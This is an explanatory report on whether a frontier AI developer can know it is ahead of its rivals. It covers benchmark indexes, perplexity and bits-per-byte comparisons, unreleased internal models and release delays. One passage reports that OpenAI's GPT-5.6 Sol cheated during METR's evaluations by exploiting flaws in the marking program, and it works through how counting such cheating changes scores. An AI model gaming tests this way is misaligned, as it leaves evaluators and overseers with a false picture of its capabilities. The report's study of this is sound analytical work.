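# Whether a frontier AI developer can know it is ahead of every rival

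## What being first means and what a developer would have to know

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Public rankings show which of these organisations sells the strongest product, but they leave out the newer models that each company keeps to itself and any secret government programme. Whether a developer can know it is ahead of all its rivals matters in practice because companies set their pace, and word some of their safety promises, partly according to who they think is ahead.

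In late 2026 most of the leading developers are American. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within a ten-day period that month, along with one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also among the leading developers. In China, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi also train large models, and how near they are to the frontier depends on the test. Arena, a website that ranks models by blind votes from users, ranked its best-placed Chinese model 22nd overall in mid-November but 9th in front-end coding, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of those rankings.

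### How a model is made, and when outsiders see it

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a deliberately simplified account of the process in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company builds a large computer and uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and the process repeats over the whole body of text. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the training compute. Developers score the trained model on text it has not seen, using its log-perplexity, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions.

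After pretraining, developers use other methods to draw useful behaviour out of the model. In finetuning, they train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also get models to write out intermediate steps before answering, called chain-of-thought reasoning. Pachocki notes that this drastically raises capability without reducing log-perplexity at all, so two companies with equally good pretrained models can end up with quite unequal products.

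Developers don't design the resulting capabilities one by one, and Pachocki describes them as hard to predict. OpenAI's staff had long been giving their models open mathematics problems. Upgrading to a better pretrained model then led to a run of major results, which surprised even the mathematicians on staff. A developer learns what a model can do by testing it, which takes time.

An internal model is one that the developer has trained and may already use, but has not released. It can be much more capable than the developer's released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they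 were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. Such self-reports are weak evidence of the size of the gain, but they suggest that the newer model was noticeably better. Other developers also have internal models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, records in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access in the first half of the year to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

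A developer can also release a model to only some customers. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. Mythos is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general product, but with fewer safeguards. A rival without access to Mythos can test Fable and still not see everything the model can do.

### Four senses of "first"

A company that calls itself first could mean any of four things:

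- it sells the best released model;
- it has the best internal model, whether or not it ever sells it;
- its models are improving faster than anyone else's;
- it is the closest to a stated threshold, such as an AI system that can do AI research without human help.

Outsiders can check whether a developer has the best released model, but even that answer depends on the measure. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. It also ranked first on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Arena's general ranking that month it was seventh, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first. Arena's voters choose the answer they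 prefer, while the two indexes combine test results, so the three rankings measure different things. The leader can also vary by subject within a single index. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall and mathematics scores, an earlier Claude model still led in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The rate of improvement is harder to see from outside. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are counted. The figure also compares Anthropic only with its own past, and a company can double its speed and still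 be slower than a rival that started faster or sped up more.

Companies choose their own thresholds. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Anthropic's published timeline puts recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor, in early 2027. The earlier date does not show that Anthropic is closer, because the two companies are describing different events.

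An invented example shows how much the four senses of being first can differ. Suppose there are four developers, and someone can see inside all of them and score every model on one index. Suppose also that the developers have agreed on a threshold, which a model meets if it completes half of a fixed set of month-long research projects unaided.

| Developer | Best released model (index points) | Best internal model (index points) | Internal gain over the past year (index points) | Research projects completed unaided |
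|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | **170** | 172 | 14 | 20% |
| Birch | 164 | **178** | 12 | 25% |
| Cedar | 158 | 169 | **24** | 15% |
| Dogwood | 162 | 171 | 10 | **40%** |

Alder has the best product. Birch has the best model but has not released it. Cedar is last on both measures but is improving twice as fast as Birch, and would catch up with Birch's internal model in nine months if both rates held (a gap of 9 points, closing at 12 points a year). Dogwood has trained its model narrowly for research work and is nearest to the threshold despite a middling index score. All four chief executives could truthfully announce that they are first. But the public sees only the first column of figures, and each developer sees only that column for the other three, so Alder has good reason to feel secure in its lead.

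### A race without a finishing line

Most races end with a result that shows who was ahead. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI will never produce such a result. They are criticizing the use of a race with China to justify light regulation in the United States, though much of their argument applies equally to companies. The White House's AI Action Plan likens the contest to the space race, but AI capability accumulates without an event like the Moon landing that would show everyone who had won. In a military rivalry, they argue, the only lasting way to win would be to permanently disable the other side, by conquest or by a credible threat of annihilation, and hardly anyone who talks about winning the race means that.

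Arbel and Tokson add that leads erode. OpenAI said little about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technical leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing chips. They answer that those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, products and staff who change employers.

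The weak point of the argument is recursive self-improvement. If a model could speed up the development of its successor, and the successor could do the same, a small lead might compound into one that nobody could close, and the first developer to get there would in effect have won. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson doubted this would happen, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. In November, METR reported that it had seen no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks to further progress, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. This weakens Arbel and Tokson's reply somewhat but hardly refutes it, since research could avoid bottlenecks at twice its old speed and still hit them at ten times.

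Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. People have proposed very different tests for this seemingly natural finish line over the decades, from reading Shakespeare and greasing a car to making coffee in a stranger's home, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even if everyone agreed on a definition, a company's announcement that it had met it would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. According to International Business Times, none of the four companies it covers has defined in a filing what winning would mean.

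Even in a race with no finish line, one developer can be ahead at any given moment. But there is no final result to prove a developer wrong, so one that mistakenly believes it is ahead may go on believing it for years. One that was right in October may be wrong by November. Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index in October 2026. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record. A claim to be first therefore means little unless the developer specifies the measure and the date.

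A developer could know that it is ahead without knowing whether being ahead is good for it. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) points out that many people building AI very fast does not mean that doing so serves their interests. It compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can.

### The three parts of the claim

In the most demanding everyday sense, being first means having the best model in existence, released or not. A developer can know it is first in this sense only if it knows its own position, it is ahead of every rival it knows of, and no project it doesn't know of is ahead of it. Each condition requires a different kind of evidence.

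A developer can judge its own position from test scores, log-perplexity figures, training records and the daily experience of its staff. This is easier than the other parts, but recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that it is not trivial. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews, yet both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's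 Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

These doubts apply more to speed and thresholds than to scores. A developer can run a fixed test on its own model at any time, and will usually know the result better than it knows how fast it is progressing or how close it is to automating its research. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models, which anyone can test.

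To know that it is ahead of each known rival, a developer would need scores for every rival's best internal model, on the same measure and at about the same date. It has only their released models, which set a lower bound, since a company's best internal model is at least as good as its best released one. If a rival's released model beats everything the developer has in-house, the developer knows it is not first. But public scores cannot confirm that a developer has the best internal model, even if its model beats every rival's released one, because rivals may have better ones they haven't released.

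Companies have reasons to keep evidence of their progress private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but he granted that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the companies. Rival developers are outsiders to one another in the same way. OpenAI has been slightly more open, publishing its log-perplexity figures, and Pachocki acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. But equivalent figures from other companies are not available, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes, and would be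 hard to compare anyway because each company tests on different data.

A developer has no scores for unknown projects, so it has to argue from the absence of evidence that they exist. A frontier project needs chips, electricity and skilled researchers in quantities that tend to leave traces. If nobody has found such traces, that is some evidence that there is no such project. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely someone would have been to notice the traces, and a search that would have missed them anyway provides none. Ruling out secret projects barely matters for a claim to have the best released model, because a secret project has released nothing. A claim to have the best internal model, or to lead the race to a threshold, can depend entirely on it.

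In this report, a developer knows it is first if it has well-founded confidence, meaning a high probability that rests on evidence for all three parts of the claim, that another informed person would reach from the same evidence, and that would fall if the evidence changed. A guess doesn't meet this standard. A developer is guessing if it would believe itself first whatever the evidence showed, or if it has evidence for one part of the claim and assumes the rest. Requiring certainty, meaning evidence that leaves no possibility of error, would be unreasonable because nobody can inspect every building in the world and a company has to act before it could be certain.

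In the invented case, Birch can partly establish that it is ahead without seeing its rivals' internal models. Its own internal model scores 178, and the best product on the market, Alder's, scores 170. Suppose Birch knows from good records of past releases that Alder's internal models have rarely been more than five points better than its products. Then Alder probably has nothing above 175. To match Birch, Cedar would need an internal model 20 points better than its product, and Dogwood would need one 16 points better. Birch can check whether either has ever had a gap close to that size. If neither has, Birch has well-founded confidence that it is ahead of its known rivals. But the records don't cover a government laboratory that has never released a model.

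## Comparing capability scores between developers

In the invented case, Birch could work out where it stood because someone had scored every model on the same index. Real developers have to compare scores that several organisations produced with different tests, settings and software. These differences can change scores by more than the gap between first and second place.

### From test answers to an index

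A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. A plain average over many benchmarks would mislead, because some are much harder than others and hardly any model has taken them all. Epoch AI deals with this through item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that Epoch put on the same scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

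P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. A computer adjusts these numbers together until the predicted chances fit the record of right and wrong answers as closely as possible. The ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

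The formula also shows why old benchmarks can't rank the leaders. If two models with abilities of 4 and 5 take a test of 43 questions that all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the weaker model answers 98.2% correctly and the stronger one 99.3%, a difference of half a question. If the questions had difficulty 4.5 instead, the scores would be 38% and 62%, a difference of about ten questions. So only tests near the leaders' level separate them, and leading models soon score close to the maximum on those. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has 43 problems left in Epoch's corrected version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% and describes it as the most the test can measure. A rival's model could solve only one more problem, even if it were much better at mathematics.

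An index score also depends on which subjects its tests cover. Epoch looked for a recent acceleration in four measures and found one in the ECI, METR's time horizons and its own mathematics index, but not in an index built from WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch warns that the accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can train heavily with reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. A developer that put its effort into law or biology might be further ahead or further behind than its index score suggests.

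### What a two-point lead is worth

GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index alone in September 2026, with 167 points. Claude Opus 5.5 tied it in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November, moving the top place from OpenAI to Anthropic in under three months.

The usual way to convert a gap in points into time is to divide it by the frontier's rate of improvement. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put that rate at about 15 points a year, and a later Epoch analysis with data to September 2026 put it at 14. At those rates, a two-point gap equals 1.6 to 1.7 months. This conversion is only as accurate as the estimated rate. Epoch found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones, but several accelerating curves fitted the data about equally well, and it could not settle on a growth rate. If the true rate today were twice the average, the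 same gap would equal about 25 days.

Epoch also re-estimates old scores when it adds results or changes the data. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 points in one edition of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in another. That 0.4-point difference equals about ten days of progress, or a fifth of a two-point lead. New models' scores probably change more, since fewer people have tested them, and on fewer benchmarks.

Release dates are a bigger problem than re-estimation. Suppose two equally capable companies both improve by 15 points a year, and each releases a model every four months, two months after the other's release. Every new model will be 5 points better than the same company's last one and 2.5 points better than the rival's current one, so the lead will switch every two months. Someone who looked at the table on a release day would see a clear leader even though the companies were equally capable. A two-point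 gap is therefore weak evidence about who is ahead, even without considering the companies' unreleased models.

### One model, several scores

A single model's score can also vary with its settings. OpenAI lets users choose how much work GPT-6 Astra does before answering, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's score on the firm's index as 57 points at the highest setting, 52 at the medium one and 43 at the lowest. In early September, Astra led the firm's table with 53 points under version 4.3 of the index. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations, and scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

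Rankings based on a single test are even less stable. Vals AI's results page for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, ranks the model 4th of 48 on one benchmark and 43rd of 107 on another. The score that placed it 4th has a margin of error of more than five percentage points either way.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that runs it through a test. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, the harness passes the model the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays in view. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing earlier information (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI put the higher figure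 in its announcement.

Both of Astra's scores are genuine, but they measure different things. The foundation treats the standard score, 62.7%, as the one to compare with other companies' models. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. The best-equipped score, 99.9%, is more useful for judging what OpenAI itself could do with Astra. Comparing it with Claude Opus 5's standard score would be a mistake, because Astra's lead would appear to be more than three to one instead of about two to one.

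METR's time horizons have a different weakness, which is that the test suite has too few long tasks to show where a very capable model starts to fail. METR records how long skilled people need for software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. This was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it called any measurement above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

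Suppose one developer's model has a true time horizon of 20 hours and its rival's model has one of 60 hours. Both would score "at least 16" hours on METR's tasks. If horizons double about every four months, as Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026), tripling takes a little over six months. So one developer could be half a year ahead of another in time horizon, and neither could tell from these scores.

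### How a developer can misjudge its own model

Many of the same problems apply when a developer tests its own model. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, further training, tools or more time to reason. Weak elicitation makes a model look worse than it is. A company that ran Astra only at its lowest setting would have scored it 14 index points too low. If the company had used a plain harness, its result on ARC-AGI-3 would have been less than two-thirds of the model's best score. A new internal model is especially easy to underrate because nobody has yet learned how to use it.

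A model can also raise its score by cheating, which means getting the marks without doing the task as the test's designers intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the marking program. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's cooperation, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating attempts.

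How evaluators count cheating can change a model's score considerably. In a hypothetical test, a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 60% if the cheating goes unnoticed, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating. The model's 50% time horizon would be shorter than these tasks by the first count, longer by the second and equal to them by the third.

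The two errors don't reliably cancel out. A developer is likely to get better performance from its own model than from a rival's, because it knows its own model's best settings and may have built the tools around it, but usually has only an ordinary customer's access to the rival's. Unless it gives the rival's model the same attention, it will tend to overestimate its lead.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

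Log-perplexity avoids several of these troubles. The evaluator gives a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) a text and records the probabilities it assigns, so there is no effort setting and no marking program to fool. This is one reason OpenAI's disclosure of November 2026 attracted so much interest. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

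*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator shows the model the first three words, records the probability it gives to "chocolate", and does the same for every other predicted token. Suppose there are three such tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and their average is 0.84. Perplexity is e raised to that average, here about 2.3, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

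OpenAI's test text is its own codebase, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot that the models did not see in training. The right-hand column of the table below converts each loss L to a probability, e⁻ᴸ, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens. OpenAI supplied all the losses except Microsoft's.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Average probability of the correct token |
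|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Jakub Pachocki, who wrote OpenAI's post, associates fluent conversation with the GPT-3.5 level and productive chain-of-thought reasoning with the GPT-4 level. He reports that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appear below 0.8. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it.

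The chart in the post shows a steep improvement in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-running research and investment in computing power and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Raschka would have liked to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Rivals presumably would too, since that would show how much of OpenAI's gain came from more computing power and how much from better methods.

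Pachocki judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of informing competitors. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor models better. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests the further motives of keeping OpenAI in the news and pressuring its competitors to publish their own figures.

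Microsoft ran its own base model on the same code almost at once, with OpenAI's permission. It has an unusual relationship with OpenAI, as a shareholder and main cloud provider, and already had access to the code. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a log-perplexity of 0.819 in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He said this put the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the figures were directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

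This was a rare case in which a developer could measure its gap with a rival on identical terms. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia processors over 38 days in August and September. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and must have finished its base model before then, so Microsoft reached this level of pretraining at least two months after OpenAI. The gap could be much longer, since the release date doesn't show when OpenAI finished the base model. Microsoft also knows how far below 0.819 OpenAI has since gone, but it can't infer from this how OpenAI's finished products would compare with its own.

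### What the figures leave out

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure, and his critics have mostly elaborated on these. The most serious weakness for judging who is ahead is that perplexity does not reflect anything a developer does after pretraining. As thezvi points out, the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Users saw an enormous difference, and nearly all of it must have come from reinforcement learning, reasoning and other work done after pretraining.

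Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, either. Google DeepMind researchers replied that a low score does not prove a model accurate, according to PYMNTS. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that the number doesn't show how an AI agent will behave once it has access to other systems, and would rather test that directly. Pachocki answers that lower losses have repeatedly brought abilities nobody had thought to test for. thezvi accepts the correlation but doubts that it shows causation, because almost everything about these models improves with time. That doubt seems fair, because although OpenAI saw its mathematical results when it moved to a model at about 0.76, a new model normally differs from the old one in more than its loss.

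Loss also has a floor above zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows where that floor is. On OpenAI's code, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, and two fifths if it were 0.70. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, while smaller gains bring larger jumps in ability. A developer that trailed by 0.02 might therefore be close behind in ability in 2026 and far behind later, even if the gap in loss stayed the same.

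Developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, which still weakens comparisons between them. OpenAI tests on code, and Pachocki concedes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they learned from. Comparisons within OpenAI's own series are also in doubt. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI hasn't corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi thinks Ord is probably wrong but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

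thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have a legal reason for not publishing its own figure. It is in the quiet period after its stock-market flotation until 14 December, and any number it published could expose it to claims about what it had left out of its prospectus.

### Bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. When a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, the model makes fewer predictions, but each is harder because it covers more text. The average loss per token therefore rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. If OpenAI's newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, as larger vocabularies usually do, a chart that doesn't correct for token length would understate the progress made since GPT-4.

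Suleyman proposed that companies report bits per byte instead. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, about one character in English, and the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on anyone's tokenizer. The calculation starts from the loss in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce, and converts it into bits by dividing by ln 2, which is about 0.693:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

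Take two invented developers, Elm and Fir, who test their base models on the same million bytes of text.

| Developer | Loss per token (nats) | Bytes per token | Tokens in the text | Total loss (nats) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | **0.80** | 4.0 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 0.289 |
| Fir | 0.84 | 4.3 | about 232,600 | about 195,300 | **0.282** |

Elm has the lower loss per token and would come first if both companies published that figure. But Fir's model makes fewer predictions, and its total error over the text is smaller, which puts Fir ahead by about 2% in bits per byte. With these tokenizers, Fir would stay ahead at any loss below 0.86. Elm could therefore appear to lead by more than the gap between MAI-Base-2 and an OpenAI model at 0.77 while actually being behind.

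Real tokenizers can differ far more than Elm's and Fir's, especially outside English. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenizers across 15 languages. GPT-2's tokenizer needed 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while newer ones from Google and Alibaba needed less than four times as many. Taylor and McCoy found in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that a similar correction for tokenizers changed how open models compared. Meta's Llama Scout predicted text substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters at a time.

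The choice of text can favor some developers even when scores are measured in bits per byte. A company whose training data contained a lot of code in OpenAI's style would score well on OpenAI's code and perhaps worse on medical notes, and OpenAI is the company most likely to have such data. A shared text would also have to be kept secret so that it didn't end up in training data, but every developer would need a score on it. Suleyman acknowledged that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's text was a special case and that comparisons with other companies would need new arrangements.

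### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its trained parameters. People often treat the gap between the best open-weight and closed models as the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. In September 2026, Xiaomi claimed that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had the best open-weight score on Artificial Analysis's index, 46.3, ahead of models from Z.ai and Moonshot AI (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). Claude Opus 5.5 led the index that month with 58.

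That gap of about 12 points comes from one set of tests, with the leading model at full effort. It is slightly smaller than the 14-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's lowest and highest settings, although the figures may come from different versions of the index. A customer who runs a closed model at a low setting to save money may therefore get no better performance than from the best free download. A developer measuring its rivals' progress would still compare the models' best scores.

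In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in intelligence, but called such estimates necessarily uncertain. At the recent pace, six months would be about seven points on the ECI. Anthropic is an interested party, because the essay argues for tighter controls on selling chips to China. The essay calls for the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, or 14 to 30 ECI points at the same pace, so a modest current lead helps its case for acting quickly.

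The best Chinese model's place in Arena's ranking shows how many models scored higher, but not by how much. One American company can fill several places with versions of a single model. The Chinese model's 22nd place in November could therefore reflect either a large gap in scores or a small gap with many models in it.

Microsoft says that, in its own comparison, MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times as efficient in pretraining as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. Efficiency here refers to the amount of arithmetic needed to reach a given result. If the claim is right, DeepSeek could still match the model by using 4 to 12 times as much computing power, so the ratio can't be read as a gap in capability or in months. The wide range suggests that the ratio depends a lot on which result is chosen.

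All these estimates could change without any Chinese company becoming better or worse at research. Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. To the extent that this is true, their scores depend on what American companies release, and would probably fall behind if those companies kept more models private. Anthropic also observes that Chinese developers seem to be shifting from releasing their best models openly to keeping them proprietary. If they are, the best open-weight model is becoming a worse guide to how capable the best Chinese models are.

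## Unreleased models and the delay before release

Outsiders can test only released models, and the developer has already had a model for some time when it comes out. The release delay is the time between a model becoming usable inside the developer and becoming available outside. If every developer had the same release delay, public rankings would be out of date but would still list the companies in the right order. But delays range from weeks to more than half a year, and some models are never released.

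### Delays that outsiders can date

Companies rarely announce when their staff began using a new model, so the table below measures each delay from the nearest documented date, such as the end of training or the first test by an outside organization.

| Model | Earliest documented date inside the developer | What happened outside | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | General release in March 2023 | About 7 months |
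| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | March 2026, METR's test of an early version | Access for about 50 partners in April 2026 | Weeks for partners, longer for everyone else |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | September 2026, when OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations | Still unreleased on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 of its manuscripts | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026, internal safety tests | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October | At least 7 weeks by 18 November |
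| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November | At least 3 months |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | August–September 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November | At least 5 weeks |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | September–October 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November | At least a few days |

The GPT-4 date comes from its system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. The months for Anthropic's three models come from the Indian Express. METR knew these models only by codenames, which don't show whether any of them has since become a product, such as Claude Fable 5.2. On 18 November OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026).

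Most of these figures are minimums, because the delays were still running on the last date in the row. Anyone who estimates a company's usual delay from its released models alone will probably get too low a figure, because this leaves out models still awaiting release, which tend to have the longest delays. METR also found a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

The end of training only roughly marks the start of the delay, because staff can use early versions before then or may have to wait for further finetuning. Rivals also need to know when a project began if they want to learn from it. Leaked data suggest that GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If so, OpenAI started training in about May 2022, and competitors who first tried GPT-4 in March 2023 were testing a design at least about ten months old.

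Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how much capability a delay before release can hide. Anthropic's best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. It then released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was only one point above the trend. Customers who tested Opus 4.7 could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was progressing at its usual pace.

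*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, converted Mythos Preview's index score into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours. That is about seven times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before the Mythos Preview announcement. The 87-hour figure is an extrapolation far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Still, the announcement changed informed opinion. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before it, estimated that AI was making research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. Its author later added a note pointing readers to revised views.

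### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside look at a developer's unreleased models. METR's staff worked from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

METR's summary of its access, which thezvi quotes, covers most of what a rival would want to see. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models, along with sample tasks and the answers to them. It also gave METR:

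- records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute;
- headcounts, and data linking progress to particular staff;
- the amounts it spent on running AI agents;
- counts of code changes;
- internal surveys and analyses.

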